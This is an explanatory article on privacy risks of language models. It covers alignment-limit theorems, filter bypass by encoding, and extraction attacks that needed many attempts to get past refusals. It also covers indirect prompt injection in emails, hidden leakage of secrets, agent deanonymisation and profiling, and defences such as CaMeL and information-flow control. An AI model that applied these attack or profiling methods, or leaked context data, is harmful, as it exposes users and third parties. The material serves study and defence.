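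### Can some prompt always bring the behaviour back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare but not impossible leaves some prompt that will bring it out. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

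Here P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt changes these weights. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times more probable under the bad component than under the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by 100, so the two components are about equally likely after three sentences, and the bad one has nearly all the weight after a few more.

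The theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how strongly an average sentence shifts the odds, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may still differ from the bad component's. Making the behaviour rarer helps only slowly, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. In tests of attitudes such as agreeableness in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, that gives between about one and seven sentences.

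Some defences make the required prompt longer. If the developer adds protective instructions to every conversation, the attacker needs more text to outweigh them. Each refusal that stays in the conversation has a similar effect. Generating n answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β sentences to the required prompt, or about 1.4 for 1,000 answers when β is 5. But β was about five times larger in a model with safety training than in one without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with the right prompt.

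The theorem assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every prompt and stays clearly different from the good one. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not divide so neatly into two components. For the theorem to apply to Dave's phone number, the model would also need a component that reliably outputs it. A non-zero probability is not in itself a leak, because a model gives every ten-digit string some tiny probability, including numbers that weren't in its training data. A prompt that only stops the model from refusing may produce an invented number.

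### Can a filter judge every possible answer?

A filter outside the model could still catch Dave's number if training failed to stop the model from revealing it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved a limit on filters that judge the meaning of an answer from its text alone. If a filter allows "The weather is fine" but forbids Dave's number, a user could ask the model to write in a code in which the sentence about the weather stands for the number. Any allowed answer can stand for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user can reverse must therefore either allow everything or block everything.

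The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code accurately. Glukhov and colleagues noted that 2023 models often made mistakes in such tasks, but expected tools for running programs to help. The assumption is more realistic for today's models. Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that collect a forbidden answer in harmless pieces. Even a filter that allows only two possible answers lets through one bit each time. A random ten-digit number contains about 33.2 bits, so 34 answers could be enough to convey it.

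This result doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and the answer together, or those that use the model's internal activity. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that it is possible to build models for which no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has this property.

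Glukhov and colleagues mention that developers can get a guarantee by letting the model return only answers from a list that people have approved in advance. A clinic could do this for questions about its opening hours, but the system would be little more than a lookup table. For general use, the researchers recommend methods from computer security, such as restricting who can use a system and watching for misuse.

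### What an attack costs

Neither set of proofs shows that attacks are easy to carry out. Wolf and colleagues prove an upper limit on how long a successful prompt needs to be, but not on the time needed to find it. In their experiments, they generated such prompts with a second model trained to behave badly, and used them to change the attitudes the target model expressed, not to recover a particular secret. Glukhov and colleagues show that a suitable code must exist, but not that an attacker can get a model to use it without anyone noticing.

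Liu and colleagues measure how many queries a strong attacker would need, on average, to extract a passage. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, they estimated that about 20 per cent of the book passages they tested could be extracted within 2³² (about 4.3 billion) queries. For a version trained to follow instructions and then to prefer paraphrases, the estimate was 0.4 per cent.

Safeguards also made extraction from commercial models harder. When Ahmed and colleagues extracted the first Harry Potter novel, they needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's initial refusal and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. The main part of the extraction from Claude still cost too little to deter someone determined to find one person's address.

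A company that runs the model on its own computers can slow these attacks by limiting queries. If a secret appears once in a million tries, an attacker with one account and 1,000 queries a day would need about 1,000 days on average. With 100 accounts, it would take ten days, so the company also has to look for accounts that work together. Liu and colleagues suggest blocking users whose queries look like systematic probing and restricting access to token probabilities. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 returned no probabilities, while Google's for Gemini returned the top 20. Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because the company has to store and examine users' conversations, which can then leak in an ordinary breach.

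Filters can also be updated faster than models. A developer can add a new pattern the day someone reports a leak, whereas retraining a large model takes weeks or months. But developers don't always act quickly. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025, and 90 days later their method still worked on some of the systems.

### After someone downloads the weights

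These protections depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. The developer may publish a filter with the model, but users can leave the filter out. The developer also can't count users' queries, close their accounts or install updates, and users can read every token's probability.

Refusals do come with a downloaded model because training builds them into its weights. However, further training (fine-tuning) can weaken or remove them. For example, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 to show behaviour it normally avoided.

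The same model can therefore be fairly safe as a hosted service but unsafe as a downloadable file. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that anyone assessing the risk should first record in what form the developer will release the model, who will receive it, and what an attacker could know and do. Findata, the Finnish authority that oversees the reuse of health data, asks for this kind of information before a model trained on such data may leave its secure environment. After the model leaves, refusals and filters offer little protection, and privacy depends on what the weights contain. Differential privacy is one protection that still applies to a downloaded copy.

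## Can a model keep secret what it is given during use?

Language models don't reliably protect private information in their context. In tests, they often put it in messages to people who shouldn't have it, and some gave answers that revealed traces of a secret number without mentioning it. Software outside the model can guarantee that certain information doesn't reach certain people, even if nobody understands how the model works. But assistants restricted this way complete fewer tasks without human help.

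### Why assistants hold private data

An assistant needs a person's calendar to arrange appointments and their messages to draft replies. An agent, which is a model that acts through other software, may also need passwords. Mireshghallah and Li describe "connectors" that link ChatGPT and Claude to users' accounts on other services, and a July 2025 update that automatically gave Gemini access to data from users' phone, messaging and WhatsApp apps.

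Assistants also store notes about users for later conversations. *FORGETMENOT* cites research that found users had not asked for 96 per cent of ChatGPT's notes, and that 28 per cent of the notes contained personal information. Its own audit tested five commercial assistants in June and July 2026, using invented people. The notes that users could see contained about 20 per cent less information than the assistants had stored. All five assistants still disclosed some details after the researchers had deleted everything, so a user can't be sure what an assistant will have in its context.

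*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes its context as one stream of tokens, which may come from several sources. An operating system can refuse to open a file for someone without permission, but a context has no such permissions. The developer's instructions, a diagnosis and a stranger's email are all tokens, and any of them can affect the reply.

An instruction such as "don't mention the diagnosis" is also just text in the context. It makes the model less likely to mention the diagnosis, but the model can still use it when computing a reply. Whether the diagnosis stays private therefore depends on how well training has taught the model to judge what belongs in each reply.

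### Tests of judgement

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, tested models' judgement about sharing private information with a benchmark called ConfAIde. GPT-4 first rated how sensitive different types of information were, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with people's. On harder questions, which used short stories about whether to share a friend's secret, the correlation fell to 0.1.

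The final test used transcripts of 20 invented meetings. In each, colleagues discussed something private about a person, such as her health, before she joined the call. The model then had to write a summary for everyone or a list of tasks for her. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 57 per cent, although both were instructed to preserve privacy.

Those models are now obsolete, and ConfAIde's meetings contained only one secret each. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests a situation closer to that of an assistant with years of notes. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal details each and about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or requesting a medical appointment. For each task, the model received all of the person's details and wrote a message to the recipient.

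On average, a message needed about seven of the details, while about 84 would have been inappropriate to include. The researchers sorted the details by asking GPT-5 to judge them as people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns. They scored only the details on which all three viewpoints agreed. A second model then checked which details each message stated explicitly.

| Model | Private details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
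|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column gives the cumulative share of private details leaked across all the tasks, with five tries at each. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 per cent of them after one try at one task, 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent after five tries at each. The small risk in each task therefore adds up for someone who uses an assistant every day.

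Models usually chose the right subject but not the right details. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82 per cent of the necessary financial details but also leaked 14 per cent of those it should have left out. Other messages disclosed a divorce case number to a human resources department and a suspended nursing licence to a landlord.

Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced its leaks, but its messages also left out more necessary information. Larger versions of Qwen-3 did better only up to a point. Having a model reason before answering was more promising, since it reduced leaks with almost no loss of necessary information.

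The results may favour GPT-5, because it was also used to decide which details counted as private. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the public version of CIMemories, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The paper used a different benchmark, PersistBench, partly because some CIMemories details make sense only when read together.

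*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can damage its judgement about privacy, so a good score on privacy tests may not last. Such a model might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes an assistant for customer service should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards, even if the new training data contains nothing private.

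### Traces of a secret in harmless answers

All these tests check the words of a reply for private information. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can leak a secret without writing it. The researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then analysed the models' answers to harmless requests unrelated to the secret.

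They recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered the whole number in 82 per cent of cases from Claude and 44 per cent from Gemini, compared with a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it. For eight-digit secrets, they recovered at most 41 per cent of the individual digits, compared with 10 per cent by chance. These figures come from the requests and methods of analysis that worked best for each model, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

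GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted much better. The researchers did no better than chance against either model when the secret had four or more digits, though both leaked some shorter secrets.

Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak the number they are protecting by avoiding it. Similarly, someone planning a surprise party on Tuesday might avoid saying "Tuesday" so carefully that a friend works out the day. The models that avoided the secret most also tended to leak most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation came mainly from the difference between leaky and resistant models, so it doesn't explain why some leaky models leaked more than others.

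Two further experiments support the explanation. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the researchers could recover only the protected one. The second experiment showed that telling a model more forcefully to protect a number can make that number easier to recover. With a brief instruction to Claude, the researchers recovered about 5 per cent of the digits, which is no better than guessing. With a long, emphatic one, they recovered 64 per cent. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini leaked heavily with every wording.

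The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the instructions single it out as confidential. The researchers could not exploit a general instruction to be discreet. The attacker also needs to know which model the assistant uses and to study that model beforehand. The secrets were random numbers, so the results don't show that an attacker could recover the text of a medical letter.

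But better models may not solve the problem. The researchers found that OLMo 3, an open model, leaked more about a two-digit secret after it was trained to follow instructions and reason.

### Why checking the text isn't enough

If an answer reveals a four-digit code without stating it, an output filter that searches for the code won't find it. A filter that checks the answer's meaning will also miss the leak, because that meaning has nothing to do with the code.

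Fairoze and colleagues measured this blind spot using 15 personal details about one of the invented people in CIMemories. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages with a random selection of these details in its context, and the researchers tried to work out from the messages which details it had been given. A model that searched the messages for explicit mentions identified 8.2 per cent of the details Claude had been given. A method adapted to Claude identified 14.0 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

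The difference is modest, and the method shows only whether a particular detail was in the context. But that can be enough to expose someone, for example if the detail is a pregnancy. Tests that count only explicit disclosures can therefore underestimate leakage.

To remove the traces, a developer would have to make the model's answers almost equally probable whatever the secret was. This resembles the guarantee that differential privacy gives for training data. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that training could achieve this when the secret is a short number, because the developer can list every possible value. But it is unclear how to train a model to protect every private fact an email might contain, since there are too many to list.

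### Hostile instructions in documents

An outsider can also try to control an assistant through the documents it reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise her new emails, and a stranger has sent one with instructions to forward her medical letters. The model receives her request and the stranger's instructions in the same stream of text, so it may follow both. The stranger doesn't need access to her account because the assistant already has it.

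Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. The discovery does not show how often the method succeeds. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking anything.

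Experiments show how much such attacks could reveal. *FORGETMENOT* reports a leakage rate of 31.9 per cent in tests of whether Gemini would disclose stored details about a user to an outside email recipient. Fairoze and colleagues placed an invented US social security number in the context of a personal agent, then used hostile instructions to make the agent conceal the digits in a harmless-looking reply. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model revealed it when asked directly. A filter could have caught most of Claude's leaks because Claude usually also wrote the number openly, but Gemini never did.

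Newer models often resist known attacks better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 tests on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. However, they warn that these attacks were fixed, and that attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model in a large test.

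Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in documents, or use a separate program to detect those instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks defeated a combination of two such defences every time, and a dozen others about as easily. These measures reduce the risk from ordinary attacks but don't guarantee protection against a determined attacker.

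### Keeping unneeded data out of the context

The simplest way to guarantee that a model won't repeat private data is to withhold the data from it. If a diagnosis has never been in the model's weights or context, no prompt can make the model repeat it, though the model might still guess it from other facts. This guarantee also covers hostile instructions and hidden traces, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

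Withholding private data from a model can leave it almost as useful. In one experiment, CIMemories kept the details needed for a task the same and gradually added ones that were inappropriate for it. GPT-5 leaked more of the inappropriate details, but its messages became no more complete. If a woman has an appointment at a cancer clinic on Tuesday afternoon, her calendar program could give an assistant only the fact that she is busy then. The assistant could still decline a meeting for her, but it couldn't reveal the appointment to her manager.

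However, something has to decide which information a task needs before the model starts. A simple rule works for declining meetings, but handling a request to "sort out my insurance claim" might require almost any letter in her files. The developer could use another model to choose the information, but that model would sometimes include too much, and the guarantee covers only what the software withholds.

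Developers can use access rights to make part of this decision. When an employee questions a company's chatbot, the software can retrieve only the documents that the employee has permission to open. It checks the employee's account, so a false claim in the prompt doesn't grant access. But this controls only what enters the model's context. An assistant acting for a woman may have permission to read her medical letter, but the access check doesn't prevent it from emailing the letter to her manager.

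### Tracking where data may go

Information-flow control adds a check when data leaves. The software labels each document with the people who may read it and gives every reply a label based on the documents the model used. Kolluri and colleagues describe the rule for combining labels:

readers of the reply = readers of document 1 ∩ readers of document 2 ∩ …

Suppose a woman and her doctor may read a letter from the clinic, while she and her manager may read her work calendar. If both documents are in the context, the software allows only the woman to read the reply, because only she may read both. Under a strict policy, it blocks any attempt to email that reply to her manager.

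The label depends on what went into the model, so the software doesn't have to find the diagnosis in the reply. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that this approach catches paraphrases and coded references that a text filter would miss. By the same logic, it would stop the hidden traces that Fairoze and colleagues found from reaching the manager, since the whole reply would carry the restriction. The check runs in ordinary code that the agent can't influence, so it works even if the agent has misunderstood its task.

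It also blocks harmless replies. The woman's assistant couldn't email "I'm busy on Tuesday" to her manager, because the clinic's letter was in its context. As an agent reads more documents, the list of permitted readers can shrink until the agent can send almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". It proposes softer labels that estimate how much information a reply carries about each source, but an estimate gives a weaker guarantee than a strict rule.

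Developers can reduce the problem by dividing the work between several agents, so that the agent that writes to the manager never has to open the clinic's letter. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools only to specific agents can make the whole system more useful.

### Separating the plan from the documents

CaMeL, a design for agents, protects the agent's decisions from hostile text. Suppose a user asks it to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague named Julie. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, it works as follows:

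1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it can't send messages or use any other tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against the developer's rules.

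If the notes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but it can only write a misleading summary. The program has no step that sends anything to a stranger, and text in the notes can't add one, even if it completely fools the second model. Hostile text could still make the second model include something in the summary that Julie shouldn't read, so the design also needs rules about who may receive which data.

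Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such rules, in systems where one agent passes tasks to others. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Although each agent was secure on its own, the remaining attacks succeeded because one agent put text from a document into its request to another, and the second agent treated the whole request as trustworthy.

They prove that this weakness affects almost any multi-agent system that reads untrusted documents, unless the system keeps instructions separate from data when its agents communicate. Their improved version keeps them separate, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

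### What the restrictions cost

The planning model must write its program before the documents have been read, which makes some tasks difficult. On a set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents lowered their success rate by less than one additional point. The reduction may therefore shrink as models improve, although rules about data would probably add to it.

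Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs of this kind reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 30 per cent. They consider the comparison unfair because many ordinary agents ask for human approval before every important action, while an agent with information-flow control needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Their own agent, Prudentia, receives the rules in advance and takes them into account when planning. Using o3-mini, it completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any human approval, compared with 24.3 per cent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action.

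Some tasks still need a person's approval. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can't safely do them without knowing whether the email is genuine. Prudentia can ask the user to approve the email once instead of each job. Asking less often also helps security, because people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

These guarantees depend on correct labels, suitable rules and trustworthy tools, and they may cover less than a user expects. Kolluri and colleagues designed their rules to stop hostile instructions, so the rules let their agent send private data to someone who isn't on the list of readers if no untrusted text influenced the decision. An assistant that had read only the woman's own calendar could therefore tell her manager about the cancer clinic. A stricter rule would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a new doctor about her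 illness until she approved the message.

A list of readers also can't express every norm about privacy. When Alice texts Bob about her divorce, software might label the message as readable by Bob and anyone he chooses to tell. Even if the software enforced that label perfectly, Bob's assistant could still pass her secret on to Charlie.

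## Can a model reveal private facts it never stored?

A model can often use a person's posts to work out where they live, how old they are or what illness they have, even when the posts state none of these things. Some models can also name the author of an anonymous text, and agents with web search can compile a profile of a person for far less than an investigator charges. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, because the person asking supplies the clues and the model interprets them using general knowledge.

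### How clues add up

Suppose a man makes four remarks on a forum under a false name:

- "Freezing on the tram again. Roll on the end of July."
- "Day off on Tuesday for a horse race. Only here."
- "Thirty years since we finished school. Reunion's on Saturday."
- "Had to check my number and inject before I could touch the cake."

A cold July suggests the southern hemisphere, and few English-speaking cities there have trams. One of them, Melbourne, has a Tuesday public holiday for a horse race, the Melbourne Cup. Australians usually finish school at 17 or 18, so he is probably 47 or 48. People who check a number and inject themselves before eating cake usually have diabetes and take insulin.

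Any of these steps could be wrong, but together they narrow the search quickly. About 5 million people live in Melbourne. If one in 40 is aged 47 or 48, and one in 50 of those takes insulin, about 2,500 people fit the description. A remark about his job might reduce that to a handful, and a school's reunion page might supply his name.

### The first large test

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this ability on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read the comments and labelled each profile with what they could work out about the person's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine models and compared the models' answers with their own labels, leaving out any labels they were unsure of.

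GPT-4 gave the same answer as the researchers 85.5 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for sex, 86 per cent for location and 62.5 per cent for income. Staab and colleagues estimate that using a model cost a hundredth as much as human labour and took 1/240 of the time.

These scores measure agreement with careful human readers, because the users never confirmed the answers. About a quarter of the labels were of the easiest kind, where the comments stated the fact more or less directly. But the researchers, unlike the models, could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from.

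A chatbot can also draw out the clues itself. Staab and colleagues simulated one that chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. A second model played the users and was told not to reveal these details, but the chatbot still got 59.2 per cent of them right.

Later systems work on more kinds of material. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four cooperating agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. Mireshghallah and Li describe an April 2025 trend in which people gave ChatGPT photographs of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners, and it often identified the place.

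### From a profile to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested whether agents could then identify the person. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

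These users had not tried to hide, so people who guard their anonymity are probably harder to identify. The agent did less well on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify, and the researchers judged nine to be right.

An attacker can also compare whole collections of accounts. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were correct, they found the right account for 45.1 per cent of the profiles. An older method that didn't use language models found it for 0.1 per cent.

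Every profile in that test had a matching account, which makes errors less common than they would be in a real search. In general,

share of matches that are correct = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching account. Among those people, T is the share the method matches correctly and F is the share it matches to the wrong account. Among people without an account, N is the share it matches to someone else's account. Suppose T is 50 per cent, and F and N are both 5 per cent. If everyone has an account, 91 per cent of the matches are correct. If only one person in 100 has one, this falls to 9 per cent.

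The attacker can compensate by keeping only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9 per cent of those people, with 90 per cent of its answers correct.

People who post more are easier to find. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to link two sets of posts by the same Reddit user, using only what the user had written about films. At the same 90 per cent standard, they linked 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

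### Recognising an author from one text

The newest models can sometimes name an author from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. It gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

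An attacker could use Fable 5.2's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep and which to discard. On the recent public texts, the model reported at least 25 per cent confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right.

The model can't have memorised who wrote the conference reviews, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities were ever public. But it had probably trained on other writing by the same people. It identified who wrote 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by users with none. Desai and colleagues also asked the model how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It later identified who wrote 76 per cent of reviews by the most familiar people and none of those by the least familiar. Recognising a writer therefore relies partly on memorised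 information about them, whereas working out that a man lives in Melbourne requires only his posts.

### What web search adds

An agent can also start with a name and search for other information about that person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and tested it on volunteers. According to one dossier, a volunteer's current relationship began in 2017 and their previous one ended in 2019. The volunteer commented that this revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent could infer the affair from the dates, even if no source mentioned it.

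According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, the researchers in this study produced dossiers on about 140 people, at about $100 each. Of these people, 89 read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27 per cent thought that disclosure could cause serious harm.

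The researchers also paid three professional investigators to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. In about four hours per person, the investigators answered 55 per cent correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that accuracy for $16 and reached 78 per cent for $70. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. The comparison was small, and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would.

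The dossiers also contained mistakes, and almost 97 per cent of the participants found at least one. In one case, the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of a participant's sister. In a detailed check of 20 dossiers, about 3 per cent of the claims were false. At that rate, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, which a reader may be unable to tell from the rest.

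### Why protecting the training data isn't enough

Suppose a developer removes everything the man in Melbourne has written from a model's training data. Anyone who pastes his four remarks into the chatbot can still get his city, age and illness. To prevent this by cleaning the data, the developer would have to remove the text from which the model learns about seasons, public holidays, schools and diabetes, which would make the model useless for many other purposes.

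Unlearning has the same limitation, since a model retrained without the man's posts would draw the same conclusions from his remarks. A differential privacy guarantee can hold while the model infers that he has diabetes, because the inference doesn't depend on his posts being in the training data. Searching the weights for his diagnosis wouldn't help either, because the model never stored it.

The experiments support this explanation. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found little evidence of it beyond common quotations and web addresses. Lermen and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason raised the share of LinkedIn profiles it matched from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent, at 99 per cent precision. Memorisation alone wouldn't explain that improvement, though it may have contributed.

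Protecting the training data could do more to prevent author recognition, because a model that has never trained on someone's writing is much less likely to recognise it. But deleting posts from the web now doesn't remove them from existing models. Differential privacy also gives prolific authors little protection if its guarantee covers each sequence separately, as VaultGemma's does.

### What might help

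Developers could train models to refuse these requests, but so far they rarely do. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Meta's models refused none of the requests and Google's refused 10.7 per cent, the highest rate, though many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to sensitive topics such as domestic violence. Three years later, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused less than 2 per cent of Desai and colleagues' requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied detailed designs for some systems to monitor journalists and activists.

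Refusals can depend on the software around the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through a more direct connection. This suggests that developers could make refusals more common. However, Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a determined attacker, because the attacker can split the work into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising, searching and comparing.

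Limits on bulk use would make it harder to profile large numbers of people. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites restrict how fast outsiders can collect posts, and that AI companies monitor their services for attempts to identify people. They didn't measure how well either would work. A stalker interested in one person needs only a few pages and one successful search, so these limits would probably do more against mass surveillance than against stalking.

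People can also rewrite their text before publishing it. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove the names, places, dates and numbers it detected in the Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Both methods reduced the number of correct answers but left many:

| Text | What the model had to identify | Original text | Rewritten text |
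|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments (Staab and colleagues) | Author's location, using GPT-4 | 86% | 55% |
| Reddit comments (Desai and colleagues) | Author's username, using Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Unpublished peer reviews (Desai and colleagues) | Author's name, using Opus 5.5 or Argon | about 41% | about 15% |

Removing details works best on facts that the writer states openly. For the five attributes that the commercial tool covered, it reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases but by only 8 on the hardest, although few cases were that hard. The tool could remove "July" and "Tuesday" from the man's posts but might leave the horse race. A stronger tool could remove that too, but this would leave little in the posts about his day off.

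### Who is responsible for an inference?

Mireshghallah and Li count inference as a privacy incident in which the model plays a part, even when a malicious user asks for it. ICLE's policy brief *LLMs Are Not Databases* objects to treating statistical inference as if the model had released a stored record. It argues that doing so would encourage developers to suppress useful abilities, and that the main privacy risk comes from what a model outputs and how people use it. The brief is mostly about what models learn in training, so it doesn't directly address a user who pastes in a stranger's posts.

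The argument for blaming the user is that a skilled investigator could do the same work more slowly. Staab et al. and Lermen et al. both describe the main change as lower cost. On this view, a stalker who uses a chatbot is responsible in the same way as one who hires a detective.

But Paleka and colleagues argue that cost protected most people, since nobody would pay for a lengthy investigation of an ordinary person. They point out that courts have recognised this kind of protection. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, although the notice was public. The 15 questions that only the agent answered suggest that the comparison with a human investigator is also becoming less accurate.

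Blaming the user makes most sense when someone deliberately asks for a stranger's secrets, and less when an assistant reveals private information without being asked. Suppose an assistant infers from a woman's calendar that she is pregnant and mentions it in a message to her manager. Neither the woman nor her manager misused the assistant, and only its developer could have prevented the disclosure.

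## What do laws require and what do developers promise?

European law gives people rights over the personal information that companies hold about them, but regulators and courts haven't settled how those rights apply to a trained model. Developers mostly promise to reduce the personal information in their training data and to block some of it in their models' answers, but they don't guarantee that none will leak.

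### Does a model contain personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers "personal data", its term for personal information. It applies when a company trains a model on Dave the plumber's forum post and when a chatbot gives his number to a user. People disagree about whether it also applies in between, when the number exists only as an effect on the model's weights. If the weights contain personal data, a company needs a legal basis even to store the model, and Dave may have rights over the model itself.

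Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) uses the example of the name Mia Müller, which a model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens refers to a person. The model's weights record only how likely one token is to follow another, which the authority considers information about language, not about Mia Müller.

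Under EU case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by legal means and without disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI also argued that an attacker trying to extract information needs expertise, time and the original training data to confirm that an answer is real, and might break German law by overcoming a model's safeguards. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

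Neither argument is very convincing. The individual letters in a text file don't refer to anyone either, because the information is in their arrangement. If a model reliably outputs a woman's phone number after her name, it has retained that arrangement in some form. Extraction can also be cheap, as in 2025, when researchers recovered most of a novel from one of Google's models for $2.44. Anyone who extracts a phone number can check it by calling.

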